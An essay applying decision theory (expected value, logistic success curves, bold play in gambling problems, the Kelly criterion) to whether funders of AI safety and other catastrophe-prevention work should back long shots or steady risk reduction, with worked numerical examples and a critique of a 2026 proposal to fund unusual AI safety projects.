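# Blue-sky research or steady risk reduction when catastrophe is likely: when long shots are worth funding

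## The choice between steady risk reduction and long shots

Governments, foundations and private donors fund work to prevent catastrophes such as a severe pandemic, extreme climate change or the loss of control over advanced AI. Most of this work is steady and reduces the risk by a modest, fairly predictable amount. Some of it consists of long shots, speculative projects with a small chance of a very large benefit, which are often called blue-sky or high-variance research. Choosing between the two is a question for decision theory, the study of rational choice when results are uncertain.

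Some people who think a catastrophe is probable argue that careful, incremental work will reduce the risk only slightly and leave catastrophe likely, so the money should go to projects that will probably fail but could avert it. Critics reply that speculative projects mostly use up money and talent that steady work needs, and that some of them make the catastrophe more likely. Mathematics supports the argument for long shots, but only under certain conditions.

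The choice comes up even in fairly small grants. *Why I funded PIBBSS* is a donor's account of giving $25,000 to an organisation that brings academics from outside computer science into AI safety. The donor wanted to fund long shots and give the field a home for "weird ideas", and worried mainly that PIBBSS might drift towards steadier work in mainstream interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside AI models.

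The theory needs only a simplified version of that donor. The donor can fund one of two applicants, one offering steady work and the other a long shot, and cares only about whether the catastrophe happens.

### Expected value and the baseline

The standard way to make such a choice is to compare expected values. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. This funder values survival at 1 and catastrophe at 0, so the expected value of any situation is the probability of survival. The baseline, s, is that probability if the funder does not make the grant. People in AI safety more often quote the probability of catastrophe, 1 − s, informally called p(doom).

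A project is then worth the average change it makes to s. Suppose one project will certainly raise s by 2 percentage points, while another has a 10% chance of raising it by 20 points and otherwise achieves nothing. Both give the world the same overall chance of survival, because the funder can average the possible values of s into a single probability. The funder therefore has no reason to prefer either project, and variance in the possible results doesn't in itself make a project better or worse.

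It helps to split the average change into two parts, since a project can turn a catastrophe into a survival and can also do the reverse:

change in s = P(turns catastrophe into survival) − P(turns survival into catastrophe)

If the baseline chance of avoiding catastrophe is s, a project can raise it by at most 1 − s and lower it by at most s. At a baseline of 2%, a project could in principle add as much as 98 percentage points and subtract no more than 2. Much of the appeal of long shots to pessimists comes from this asymmetry. But a large possible gain is not evidence that any given project would come close to achieving it.

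### Why a high p(doom) does not settle the matter

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, warned against judging an action's usefulness by the size of the risk it addresses. A Pascal's mugging is a demand that someone give up something real in return for a minute chance of an astronomical benefit. Some critics say AI safety work fits this description. A common reply is that it cannot, because p(doom) is high.

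Thornley answers with a story in which God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads and hell on tails. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think the chance that he can do it is absurdly small, but he replies that this isn't a mugging, because the probability of hell is 50%. Nobody should pay for that reason. The 50% is the baseline risk, but the decision depends on the chance that paying changes the outcome from hell to heaven.

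Thornley nonetheless thinks that the critics are wrong about AI safety. He argues that most of his readers are at most about four personal connections away from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so their chance of making a difference is far higher than the mugger's. This step is rather loose, though the logical point doesn't depend on it. The number of connections doesn't show how often such chains change a decision. People who might avert a catastrophe might also help to cause one, and that risk has to be subtracted from the chance of averting one.

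*Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* concedes that it is counter-intuitive to treat a 10^−20 chance of a benefit of 10^40 as equivalent to a certain benefit of 10^20 when making decisions, even though the two have the same expected value. But people routinely insure or take precautions against one-in-a-million risks, and nobody regards this as a case of Pascal's mugging. Small contributions also add up. If a thousand similar grants each raise s by a hundredth of a point, together they raise it by ten points, and a rule that rejects each one as negligible loses the whole gain.

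So a funder who thinks we are probably doomed still needs a reason why a low baseline chance of avoiding catastrophe would favour long shots over steady risk reduction.

### The success curve

The reason, if there is one, lies in how progress affects the chance of survival. Research changes s indirectly, by producing understanding, tools or safeguards. If each unit of progress always added the same amount to s, the spread of a project's results would be irrelevant. On the usual view, though, a little more progress hardly helps when a problem is far from solved, because the safeguards still fail, or when it is nearly solved, because they already work. It helps much more in between. Plotted against progress, the chance of survival therefore follows an S-shaped success curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

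The usual formula for it is the logistic function,

s = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where x measures progress and x = 0 corresponds to a 50% chance. The name "logistic success curve" appears in the title of a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*; its author, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, later proposed to measure the worth of safety work on the x scale.

Thomas Kwa gave a short justification for the formula in a comment under an essay that Yudkowsky published in 2022. Suppose that the quality of the research, q, has to exceed some threshold of difficulty, D, and that nobody knows D. The probability of survival is then the probability that D is below q. Let the funder's beliefs about D follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one but with somewhat heavier tails, with its centre at m and its width set by k. The probability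 that D lies below q is

s = 1/(1 + e^(−(q − m)/k)),

which is the success curve, with x = (q − m)/k. Dividing s by 1 − s gives the odds of survival, and these come to e^x. Taking the natural logarithm leaves x:

ln(s/(1 − s)) = x.

That logarithm is the log-odds. One more unit of research quality always adds 1/k to it, whatever the centre m is. An optimist and a pessimist who disagree greatly about how hard the problem is can therefore agree about how much a given piece of research raises the log-odds, if they are equally uncertain (have the same k).

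An optimist and a pessimist will not agree about what the research is worth. An advance that doubles the odds of survival, adding about 0.69 to the log-odds x, raises the probability of survival s from 80% to about 89% for the optimist, but from 1% to just under 2% for the pessimist. The slope of the curve is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at the midpoint and about 0.018 at a baseline of 1.8%, so the same small step in x raises s roughly fourteen times as much at the midpoint. When the pessimist complains that incremental work "won't change the outcome", the complaint is that it raises the chance of survival only slightly.

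Below 50% the curve bends upward, so a step up in x raises s by more than an equal step down lowers it. Suppose a coin flip moves x up or down by 2, starting from x = −4, where the chance of survival s is 1.8%. A win takes s to 11.9% and a loss takes it to 0.2%. The average is 6.1%, more than three times the baseline, even though the gamble makes no progress on average. Above 50% the curve bends downward, and the same flip from x = 2 cuts the average chance of survival from 88% to 74%. Whether the spread in outcomes helps or hurts therefore depends on where on the curve the gamble starts.

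This reasoning assumes an S-shaped curve, but the curve may have a different shape. Cotton-Barratt, in a series on how to prioritise research, argued that when a problem's difficulty is unknown, the expected benefits often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same benefit. Returns then diminish from the start, with no flat stretch at the bottom of the curve where modest efforts are wasted. A funder who accepts this model should therefore be wary of gambling with the amount of effective effort.

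Which curve applies depends on what the funder thinks makes the problem hard. An article from the Global Priorities Project, a group that studied how to set priorities among causes, describes a goal with an uncertain part and a long, repetitive part of known difficulty 1,000. Success requires at least 1,000 units of effort, and beliefs about the total may cluster just above that figure, so the curve is flat and then steep. The article also describes a goal with a known slow route of difficulty 100,000 and perhaps some quicker one. In that case the chance of success rises gradually with effort, roughly as Cotton-Barratt describes, until effort approaches the amount needed for the slow route. A pessimist who can identify a large block of unavoidable work therefore has better reason to think they are on the flat part of an S-curve than one who has no idea how hard the problem is.

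### One pair of projects at different baselines

This example assumes the S-curve and compares the two applicants' projects. Steady work adds 0.5 to x for certain. The long shot has a 10% chance of adding 4, a 20% chance of subtracting 2, and a 70% chance of changing nothing. Its average effect on x is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so it is the worse project when measured by average progress.

At x = −4, the baseline value of s is 1.8%. Steady work raises s to 2.9%, a gain of 1.1 points. The long shot has a 10% chance of raising s to 50%, which adds 4.8 points to the expected gain, and a 20% chance of lowering it to 0.2%, which subtracts 0.3. The expected net gain is 4.5 points, about four times the gain from steady work.

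If the same project starts from x = 2 instead, the baseline s is 88%. Steady work raises s to 92.4%, a gain of 4.3 points. If the long shot succeeds, s rises to 99.8%, but the baseline leaves so little room for improvement that the 10% chance of success adds only 1.2 points. If it backfires, s falls to 50%, and the 20% chance of that subtracts 7.6 points. On net, the long shot lowers s by 6.4 points.

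| x | Baseline s | Steady work (points) | Long shot (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.005% | +0.003 | +0.023 |
| −4 | 1.8% | +1.1 | +4.5 |
| −2 | 11.9% | +6.3 | +5.6 |
| 0 | 50% | +12.2 | −2.8 |
| 2 | 88% | +4.3 | −6.4 |

With these numbers, the long shot is the better choice only when the baseline chance of avoiding catastrophe is under about 11%, well below the 50% point where the curve changes its bend. Between 11% and about 37%, the long shot still helps, but steady work helps more. Above 37%, the long shot does net harm. Steady work has the advantage of moving x forward on average, which matters most where the curve is steep. A funder's p(doom) would therefore need to be close to 90% to justify this particular long shot over this particular steady work, and 60% or 70% would not be enough.

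The top row of the table is for someone even more pessimistic. At x = −10, the long shot is eight times as good as steady work, but it raises the chance of survival by only about one in four thousand, because even a leap of 4 ends far down on the flat part of the curve. Greater pessimism makes the long shot look better by comparison while making both projects less valuable, which is Thornley's point again. One in four thousand is well above the one-in-a-million risks that people take precautions against, so the grant may still be a good one, though not because p(doom) is high.

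Half a unit of log-odds is a realistic step for a whole field, but not for an ordinary grant. Scaling the example down does not help the case for steady work, however. Dividing the steady step and the long shot's chances of success and harm by a thousand makes the long shot about five times as good as the steady step at x = −4, rather than four times. The point of indifference moves only from about 11% to 12.5%.

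### Assumptions behind the arithmetic

The calculation assumes that the funder knows the baseline, but in practice s is a guess, and the two baselines in the example lead to opposite decisions. A reader of *Let's fund weird AI safety projects*, a 2026 proposal, also commented that a 5% chance of survival might mean either of two things. The world might be in a bad state where survival depends on luck, or there might be a 5% chance that the problem was easy all along, in which case a wild project mainly puts a good outcome at risk.

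It also assumes that the long shot really could produce a rare, very good result. At x = −4, nearly all of the long shot's value comes from its 10% chance of a huge success. If the true chance is below about 3%, and the chance of harm stays at 20%, steady work is the better grant even at x = −4. It is hard to tell 3% from 10% when the research has no track record and its proponents supply the estimate. The donor who funded PIBBSS admitted they did not really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and preferred to defer to experts.

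The possible harm must also be limited. At a baseline survival chance of 1.8%, it seems to be. Even if the long shot's rare worst result eliminated all chance of survival, a 20% risk of that result would lower the overall chance by less than 0.4 points. If the baseline is really 88%, the possible loss is much larger. The harm is also limited only because the funder counts nothing except survival. A project that brings the catastrophe forward by ten years, or makes it worse, does damage that s does not measure.

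Finally, the long shot has to produce results before the catastrophe. The example assumes immediate success, but speculative research may take decades, and someone with a high p(doom) may also expect the catastrophe soon. If the long shot has only a 20% chance of having any effect, good or bad, in time, its 4.5 points at x = −4 fall to 0.9, and steady work, at 1.1, is again the better choice.

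## A debtor in a casino: when bold betting is the best way to reach a target

In 1965 the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage published *How to Gamble If You Must*. Chen, Grigorescu and Shepp retell the book's best-known problem in *How to Gamble If You Must (and if you really hate to gamble)*. The mafia will kill a debtor unless she repays a fixed sum. She has only part of the money, and her only way to get more is to gamble at a casino. If the debt is $100, then $99 is worth no more to her than nothing, so her success curve is a vertical step at $100.

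Dubins and Savage's answer was bold play, which means staking everything unless a smaller bet would reach the target in one win. With $25, the debtor stakes all of it. If she wins, she has $50 and stakes everything again, but with $75 she would stake only the $25 she needs. They proved that no other strategy gives a better chance of reaching the target when the casino offers only one kind of bet and that bet is unfavourable.

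### Why large bets beat small ones

Kyle Siegrist, a mathematician, wrote a tutorial named after the book, and the formulas in Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* show where the result comes from. The debtor ends with either $100 or nothing, so her chance of success is her average final sum divided by 100. A bet on red at an American roulette wheel wins 18 times in 38 and pays the amount staked, so each dollar she stakes loses her 2/38 of a dollar on average, or about 5.3 cents. Starting from $25, this gives

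P(success) = (25 − 0.0526 × average total staked)/100.

Her best strategy is therefore the one that stakes the least money in total, on average, before she either reaches the target or goes broke. Under bold play she stakes $25, and 18 times in 38 she wins and stakes another $50. Her total stake averages $48.68, so she loses an average of $2.56 to the house edge and has a 22.4% chance of success. Calculating the chance directly gives the same result, since she needs two wins in a row and (18/38)² is 22.4%. If she bets $1 at a time instead, she makes about 474 bets and loses $24.97 of her $25 on average, and her chance of success falls to 0.03%, or roughly one in 2,900.

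Siegrist shows that bold play is one of infinitely many optimal strategies, some of which begin with smaller stakes. A debtor with $30 can stake $20, aiming for $50 first, and have the same chance of reaching her target as if she had staked all $30. A long series of small bets would hurt her odds, because each one gives the house another chance to win.

### Favourable bets reverse the advice

Suppose the bet wins 51% of the time instead. Each dollar staked gains 2 cents on average, so the debtor wants to stake as much as possible in total before the game ends, which she does by betting small.

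| Strategy, from $25 to $100 | Bet wins 18 times in 38 | Bet wins 51% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $1 bets | 0.03% | 64% |
| $5 bets | 9.6% | 33% |
| $25 bets | 21% | 27% |
| Bold play | 22% | 26% |

With 25-cent bets her chance at the 51% table rises to 98%, and Siegrist shows that it approaches certainty as the bets shrink.

She is equally far behind in both columns, yet the best strategy in one is the worst in the other. At least when there is no time limit, the best strategy depends on the odds, not on how far she is from the target. If the odds are bad, caution is unwise even when she is close. With $75 of the $100 already in hand at the roulette wheel, bold play succeeds 72% of the time and $1 bets only 7%. The theorem therefore doesn't support the common intuition that people who are far behind should gamble and people who are ahead should play safe.

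### Adding a deadline

Small bets take too long for a debtor who has to pay at dawn. Starting with $25, the $1 bettor at the 51% table makes about 1,970 bets on average before the game ends, which takes about 33 hours at one bet a minute.

Sudderth and Weerasinghe (1989), in *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time*, studied a player who must reach a goal by a fixed time and can change the stake from moment to moment. The drift of the player's fortune, μ, is its average rate of change, and its volatility, σ, measures how widely it swings. They proved that if a single choice makes both σ and μ/σ² as large as possible, that choice gives the player the best chance of reaching the goal in time.

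Doubling the stake doubles μ and σ, which halves μ/σ². When the bets are unfavourable, μ is negative, so halving μ/σ² raises it towards zero. The largest stake then maximises both μ/σ² and σ, and bold play remains optimal when time is limited. When the bets are favourable, a larger stake raises σ but lowers μ/σ², so no stake maximises both and the theorem doesn't determine which is best.

Browne (1999), in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, solved the favourable case for an investor who can adjust her holdings continuously. Her best possible chance of reaching the goal in time is

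Φ(Φ⁻¹(x) + θ√T).

Here x is the share of the goal she already holds (after allowing for any safe interest she could earn) and T is the time left. The quality of the bets, θ, is their average gain divided by the standard deviation of their results. Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability under the normal curve, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse.

The 51% table offers a check on the formula. Suppose the debtor has time for 100 bets and can choose any stake. At fair odds, $25 buys a ticket that pays $100 in some set of cases with a total probability of 25%, and she can in effect build such a ticket by adjusting her stakes as she goes. She should choose the cases in which she wins most often. For 100 bets that means roughly 54 wins or more, which a fair coin produces about a quarter of the time and a 51% coin a little under a third. Browne's formula gives a matching result. An even-money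 bet at 51% gains 0.02 of the stake on average, with a standard deviation of almost exactly 1, so θ is 0.02 per bet. Φ⁻¹(0.25) is −0.674, and adding 0.02 × √100 gives −0.474, which corresponds to a probability of 32%.

With time for 2,500 bets, her chance would be 63%, and with 10,000 it would be 91%. If θ is zero, the formula gives x for any deadline, as it should, because no strategy can improve on 25% in a fair game.

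By the same reasoning, a debtor with $25 and 100 bets left should stake about $3.20. One-dollar bets would be hopeless, since she would need to win at least 88 of the 100. If she had $25 and only ten bets left, she should stake about $10. The stake is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of bets left and, as long as the bets are favourable, doesn't depend on how favourable they are. When the odds are good, a deadline therefore calls for bolder bets, but she should use full bold play only at the very end.

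All of this assumes that a near miss is worth nothing. *Hedging goals* (Krabichler and Wunsch, 2023) extends Browne's approach to investors who also care how far short they fall. This describes many dangers better, because partial safeguards may reduce the damage even if they don't prevent it.

### Where bold play fails

Added urgency does not always strengthen the case for staking everything. Chen, Shepp and colleagues (2005), in *On Optimality of Bold Play for Primitive Casinos in the Presence of Inflation*, describe a "Mr. G" who has $20,000, owes a loan shark $100,000, and will be killed at dawn if he cannot repay it. His debt grows by a fixed percentage each time he bets. If his bets pay the amount staked, he should play boldly. But earlier work by Chen, Shepp and Alan Zame had found that bold play can fail to be optimal when an unfavourable bet pays r times the stake, with r greater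 than 1, and the interest charged per bet is at least 1/r (it must also be below r, or he can never catch up). On a 35-to-1 bet, interest of 3% is high enough for this to happen.

The reason is that a gambler who keeps a little money back can still recover with a win at long odds. Suppose a bet pays two to one and wins 30% of the time, and a debt of $100 grows by half at each bet. A gambler with $49 who plays boldly throughout has an 11.4% chance of paying off the debt. If he stakes $30.25 first and plays boldly after that, his chance is 11.6%. The result is surprising, but the difference in this example is so small that it hardly matters in practice.

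A limit on the number of bets can matter much more. Yao (2007), in *On Optimality of Bold Play for Discounted Dubins-Savage Gambling Problems with Limited Playing Times*, proved that bold play is optimal for unfavourable bets with limited playing time if a win pays no more than the stake and comes up at most half the time. He also showed that the condition is necessary. To see what goes wrong without it, take the same two-to-one bet, a fixed debt of $100, $30 in hand and time for three bets:

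- Bold play stakes all $30. A win brings $90 and leaves two chances to win the last $10, but a loss ends the game. The overall chance is 15.3%.
- A first stake of $15 brings $60 if it wins, which also leaves two chances to finish. If it loses, the remaining $15 can still reach $100 with two wins. The overall chance is 21.6%.

Staking everything is a serious mistake here, even though every bet is unfavourable and time is short. Speculative research is more like these long-odds bets than like a bet on red at roulette, so this exception deserves more attention than it usually gets in discussions of the theorem.

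Casinos may also cap the stake. Schweinsberg (2004), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, describes an example that works as follows with a target of $100 and a cap of $30. If a gambler with $49 stakes $30 and loses, she has $19, and three wins take her only to $98. If she stakes $29 and loses, she has $20, and three wins take her to exactly $100. The smaller stake is better if wins are rare enough. Schweinsberg proved that when the cap is an irrational fraction of the target, the boldest permitted strategy is never optimal at unfavourable odds. He also notes Dubins's result that bold play can fail when the chance of winning depends on how much the gambler has.

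The statistician Yehuda Vardi asked how a gambler should play in a casino that offers every possible set of odds, all with the same average loss per dollar. Chen, Grigorescu and Shepp report that her best plan is a series of long shots, each a small bet at odds so long that a single win would reach the target. With $25 she might stake $1 at 75 to 1, then $1 of her remaining $24 at 76 to 1, and so on until she wins. At roulette's house edge this gives her a chance of almost 24%, against 22.4% for bold play on red. It also beats staking all $25 at three to one, though only by a fraction of a point, because an early win saves her from exposing the rest of her money to the house edge. For a debt that also grows with each bet, Grigorescu, Chen and Shepp (2007) found in *Optimal Strategy for the Vardi Casino with Interest Payments* that the best plan departs from bold play once the gambler's fortune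 is above a critical level.

### The rule against staking everything

The best-known rule about how much to bet seems to contradict Dubins and Savage. In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out how a gambler with repeated favourable bets can make her money grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet that wins with probability p, she should stake a fraction 2p − 1 of her money, which means staking everything only if she is certain to win.

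Suppose an even-money bet wins 60% of the time. A gambler who stakes everything ten times in a row multiplies her money by 1,024 if she always wins, and on average she ends with about six times what she started with. But she has a 99.4% chance of going bankrupt. The Kelly stake is 20% of her money on each bet, which typically multiplies it by about seven and a half after 100 bets. If she stakes 40% each time, her money tends to shrink, even though every bet is in her favour.

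Some people who worry about dangerous technology apply this to civilisation as a whole. They argue that most new technologies are good bets, and that when one goes wrong, society loses something and can try again. But building one that might kill everyone means staking the whole bankroll, so they say civilisation should refuse even if the odds look good. A society that keeps accepting such bets will eventually lose one. If it takes ten gambles, each with a 90% chance of survival, it has only a 35% chance of surviving them all.

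One objection is that research consists of thousands of separate projects, each a small stake, and that bets can grow under the Kelly rule as earlier ones pay off. This works only if the early failures are survivable and people notice them in time. Another objection is that no single country or company can stop civilisation from taking the bet.

Each rule is correct for its own situation, and the situations differ mainly in what happens to someone who refuses to bet. Kelly's gambler keeps her money if she stays at home, has no deadline, and can expect good bets to keep coming. At the 51% table she would stake 2% of her money on each bet, starting with 50 cents of her $25, and would typically need about 7,000 bets to reach $100. Under Kelly's rule, she would not bet at all if the odds were unfavourable, but refusing to bet would be fatal for the debtor.

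Someone can therefore oppose building a dangerous technology on Kelly's grounds and still favour long shots to make it safe. A civilisation that would probably be fine without the technology is in the position of Kelly's gambler when it decides whether to build it. If others are building it anyway and the safeguards are falling behind, a funder of safety research is closer to the debtor. The disagreement is then a factual one about what happens if nobody gambles.

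### Firms that are about to run out of money

Start-up founders have a similar rule of thumb. A company that will run out of money before it breaks even should try high-variance strategies, while one on course to become profitable should not bet a large part of its value, even at favourable odds. The usual example is FedEx's founder, Fred Smith. After the company failed to get a crucial loan, the story goes, he took its last $5,000 to Las Vegas and won $27,000 at blackjack, enough to cover a $24,000 fuel bill and keep FedEx going for another week.

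Smith's position fits the theorem. He had a fixed target, an immediate deadline and no better source of money. But even in a fair game, no strategy turns $5,000 into $24,000 more than about 21% of the time, and we don't hear about the founders who gambled and lost. The winnings also kept FedEx running for only a week, so the gamble made sense only because the company's chances after that were better than the odds at blackjack.

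The comparison with firms fails when others bear part of the loss. A bankrupt firm's owners can't lose more than they put in, and creditors pay for part of the failure, so the owners may favor a gamble that is bad overall. A funder who cares about everyone also counts the losses that fall on others, so shifting losses to them doesn't justify such a gamble.

### What unfavourable odds mean for research

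In research, the debtor's money corresponds to the safeguards that exist so far, and the debt to what it would take to avoid the catastrophe. The odds are unfavourable if what is needed grows faster than steady work can add to the safeguards. Suppose a field needs 100 units of progress and has 25, and steady work adds five a year. If the growing danger raises the requirement by eight units a year, the gap widens by three each year, and steady work fails unless something unusual happens. If the requirement rises by only two, the gap closes by three a year and steady work reaches the target in 25 years.

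A pessimist might put the chance of catastrophe at 90% whether steady work is losing ground or gaining it. If steady work is losing ground, the chance is high for that reason, and the funder should look for something bolder. If it is gaining, the chance could still be high because the catastrophe is likely to come within ten years. The case for long shots then depends on how reliable the estimate of the time left is. If steady work is gaining and there is no such deadline, the funder should keep making small, favourable bets, however large the remaining gap looks.

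Even a funder whose odds really are unfavourable has little reason to put everything into one project. A growing danger is more like Mr. G's debt than like a fixed debt, and most research projects can use only so much money, which acts like a limit on the size of a bet. When the payoffs are large compared with the cost, the casino results favour keeping some money for another attempt, or spreading it over a series of long shots, any of which could succeed alone.

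## The 2026 proposal to fund unusual AI safety projects

*Let's fund weird AI safety projects*, a 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies something like the debtor's reasoning to AI safety grants. Many people in the field say that a catastrophe is likely and perhaps only a few years away. The author thinks their funding doesn't match those beliefs, because much of it goes to projects that assume "business as usual".

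The author's alternatives include buying out compute chokepoints, the few points in the supply of computing power that AI developers can't do without, protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, physically if necessary, and working with religious groups. The author also mentions human intelligence amplification, or making people smarter so they can solve the problem. These are illustrations, and the author doesn't claim that any of them would work.

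### Three premises

The argument starts from the fairly common view that most current AI safety work is useless. Let g be the amount by which a steady grant raises the baseline s. If this view is right, g is close to zero, and a funder loses almost nothing by turning steady work down. One reader of the essay was even more pessimistic about technical safety research, arguing that it lets AI companies point to their safety teams while they carry on as before, which would make g negative.

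Because g is the value of the next grant, not the average grant, a funder can reach a low g without thinking so badly of the field. In *The Flood*, an essay about AI safety money in American politics, Leicht expects many employees of AI companies to become very rich when those companies go public. He says Washington has only a handful of advocacy organisations in a position to use their money. If those organisations already have about as much as they can spend well, another million dollars may achieve very little, even though the first million was worth a lot.

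The second premise is that unusual projects have a fatter upper tail. Even if they are also useless by default, the author says, their results vary more, so their best results are better. The author contrasts a successful project to test AI models for dangerous abilities with successful human intelligence amplification, and asks whether each would make the world radically better. The contrast is fair, but it leaves out how likely each success is. In the first section's example, the long shot lost its advantage when its chance of success fell below about 3%. There is some evidence from science funding on whether backing risky work produces more of the rare successes, but it doesn't come from AI safety.

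A project can also be unusual without having a fat upper tail. Relocating a whistleblower is an odd thing for an AI safety funder to pay for, but the likely benefit is modest and fairly predictable, and at least one charity already offers whistleblowers safe housing and psychological support. A Christian reader thought that funders greatly undervalued work with churches, which have lobbyists, local reach and people's trust. That may well be true, but it's an argument for neglected steady work, and someone with a p(doom) of 10% should find it just as convincing as someone who thinks catastrophe is likely.

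Ambition is not a reliable sign either. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, wanted the typical AI safety researcher to take on much more ambitious problems, and complained that jobs and funding push people the other way. He wanted to celebrate researchers whose bold projects had failed, unless the work was likely to do active harm. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replied that he was glad the Alignment Research Center had tried its ambitious work. He was much less happy about mechanistic interpretability research, which he thought had probably been bad for the field because of what the same people could have done instead. He also thought the air of ambition around it had made the research worse. In his view, g was well above zero for those researchers.

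The third premise concerns the lower tail. Critics can object that unusual projects also have worse bad results. The author replies that extinction cuts off the lower tail, so the worst results of ordinary and unusual projects are about equally lethal. This is true of how bad the worst result can be, but it ignores how likely that result is. A project with a 30% chance of ruining everything is worse than an otherwise identical project with a 0.1% chance.

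Two supporting arguments are weaker than the premises. The author says grantmakers were slow to take seriously the idea that human-level AI might come soon, then AI governance, then the activism of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. Unusual projects, the author says, are next. But these three ideas all looked better later, and nobody has counted the ideas that funders were right to ignore.

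The author also asks readers to imagine that it is 2029 and that events have roughly followed *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass humans. Readers then consider whether their activities in 2026 would look sane. The exercise is useful for people who don't act on what they say they believe, but it tests a decision against only one possible future. That can make preparing for that future seem worth almost any price, just as anyone who imagines their house burning down will wish they had bought more insurance.

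### When there is little to lose

"Nothing to lose" is literally true only if s is zero. For any other baseline, the funder needs to weigh the possible gain against the possible loss. Let p be the chance that the long shot prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, and q the chance that it causes one in a world that would otherwise survive. Since catastrophe has a probability of 1 − s without the project, the long shot adds p(1 − s) to the chance of survival and takes away qs. It beats steady work when

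p(1 − s) − qs > g.

If g is zero, this becomes

q/p < (1 − s)/s.

The right-hand side is the odds of catastrophe. At a baseline survival chance of 5%, those odds are 19 to 1, so the funder can accept a project that is up to 19 times as likely to destroy the remaining chance as to save the world. For example, a project that saves the world 5% of the time and dooms it the other 95% leaves the overall chance of survival unchanged at 5%.

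The table gives the highest tolerable q/p when g is zero and the highest tolerable q for a long shot with a 2% chance of saving the world.

| Baseline s | Highest q/p if g = 0 | Highest q if p = 2% and g = 0 | Highest q if p = 2% and g = 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 38% | 18% |
| 10% | 9 | 18% | 8% |
| 20% | 4 | 8% | 3% |
| 50% | 1 | 2% | 0% |

Most of the tolerance for harm is gone long before the baseline p(doom) falls to 50%. Going from a p(doom) of 95% to 80% cuts the tolerable ratio from 19 to 4, even though two pessimists with those estimates might seem to differ only slightly.

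The last column shows how much the results depend on the first premise. If steady work would add one percentage point, the tolerable risk of harm at a 5% baseline falls by more than half. If the long shot's p were 0.5%, it would be worse than that steady grant at every baseline, however pessimistic, even if it could do no harm, because p(1 − s) is never more than p.

The author accepts that desperate measures may not help and may even backfire, but doubts that funders avoid unusual projects because they have calculated this. The author thinks funders avoid them because they don't seem normal. That is plausible, and the condition is one way to do the missing calculation, although it leaves out harm that s doesn't capture, such as bringing the catastrophe forward. The condition also clarifies what "little to lose" means. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of survival is worth 400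 million lives in expectation.

### Doubt about which world we are in

The condition is harder to apply than it looks, because p and q depend on why the baseline is low. The reader's objection from the first section applies here, since a p(doom) of 95% may describe one bad situation, or it may reflect uncertainty about whether the problem is easy or nearly hopeless.

The first section's two projects are steady work that adds 0.5 to x and a long shot with a 10% chance of adding 4 and a 20% chance of subtracting 2. Suppose two funders both put the chance of survival at 4.4%. One is certain that x is −3.08. The other thinks there is a 95% chance that the world is hopeless, with x at −10, and a 5% chance that it is easy, with x at 2.

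| | Single known world | Mixture of hopeless and easy worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline s | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| p, chance that the long shot prevents a catastrophe | 7.0% | 0.09% |
| q, chance that it ruins a survival | 17% | 8.7% |
| q/p | 2.4 | about 100 |
| Effect of the long shot | +6.0 points | −0.3 points |
| Effect of steady work | +2.7 points | +0.2 points |

Both funders can tolerate a q/p of up to about 22 if g is zero. The long shot is far inside that limit for the first funder, for whom it is worth more than twice as much as steady work, but far outside it for the second. In the hopeless world, even a leap of 4 raises the chance of survival to only about a quarter of a percent, so the project almost never saves anyone. Nearly all of the second funder's 4.4% comes from the easy world, where the long shot can do a lot of harm.

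The long shot would still be the worse choice for the second funder even if it carried no risk of harm. It would add about 0.08 points, compared with 0.2 from steady work, and most of its gain would come from the easy world too. So the objection doesn't depend on unusual projects being dangerous. In a mixture like this one, ordinary improvements to a world that is already likely to survive do more good than breakthroughs in a world that is beyond help.

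Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave a reason to take easy worlds seriously in *Success without dignity* (2023). He described how humanity might avoid catastrophe without any great breakthrough if companies built very powerful AI soon, in a world much like today's. In his scenario, the first AI systems with roughly human abilities turn out to be safe enough after fairly basic precautions, partly by luck. People then use many copies of them to do further safety research, improve security and guard against more dangerous systems. Karnofsky didn't say this was bound to happen, and he regarded the risk of catastrophe as serious.

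A plausible story about survival doesn't establish how probable survival is. But the second funder needs only a 5% chance of an easy world, which is hard to rule out. Pessimists who put s at 5% must also base that number on some way we could survive. If they have something like Karnofsky's story in mind, they are closer to the second funder than to the first, and they would be wrong to conclude that we should gamble because we're probably doomed.

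The objection depends, though, on survival being extremely unlikely in the hopeless worlds. At x = −10 the chance of survival is about one in 22,000. Steady work keeps its advantage only if that chance is below roughly one in 700. If it's one in 500, the long shot is the better grant again, even with the same 5% chance of an easy world. Nobody can tell one in 500 from one in 22,000 when judging a technology that doesn't exist yet. The long shot also wins if the second funder gives as little as a 14% probability to the first funder's picture and keeps the rest on the mixture.

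The mixture objection is correct that a funding strategy can't be derived from a single number, but it doesn't show that steady work is better in general. In practice, it is a reason to look for long shots that would do little harm in an easy world. Protecting whistleblowers would probably qualify, but buying out compute chokepoints might not. In Karnofsky's story, a good outcome depends on reasonably careful developers having capable AI systems to work with, and a clumsy purchase could hold those developers back while less careful ones found other suppliers.

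### Outcomes worse than extinction

The argument so far has treated extinction as the worst possible outcome, which is why a low baseline limits the harm. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) considers a future he ranks below extinction, in which humanity survives for a billion years but nearly everyone lives in constant pain, perhaps because a small oligarchy has enslaved them. He compares it with a long happy future, a fairly good one, and a short mediocre one that ends in extinction within a century.

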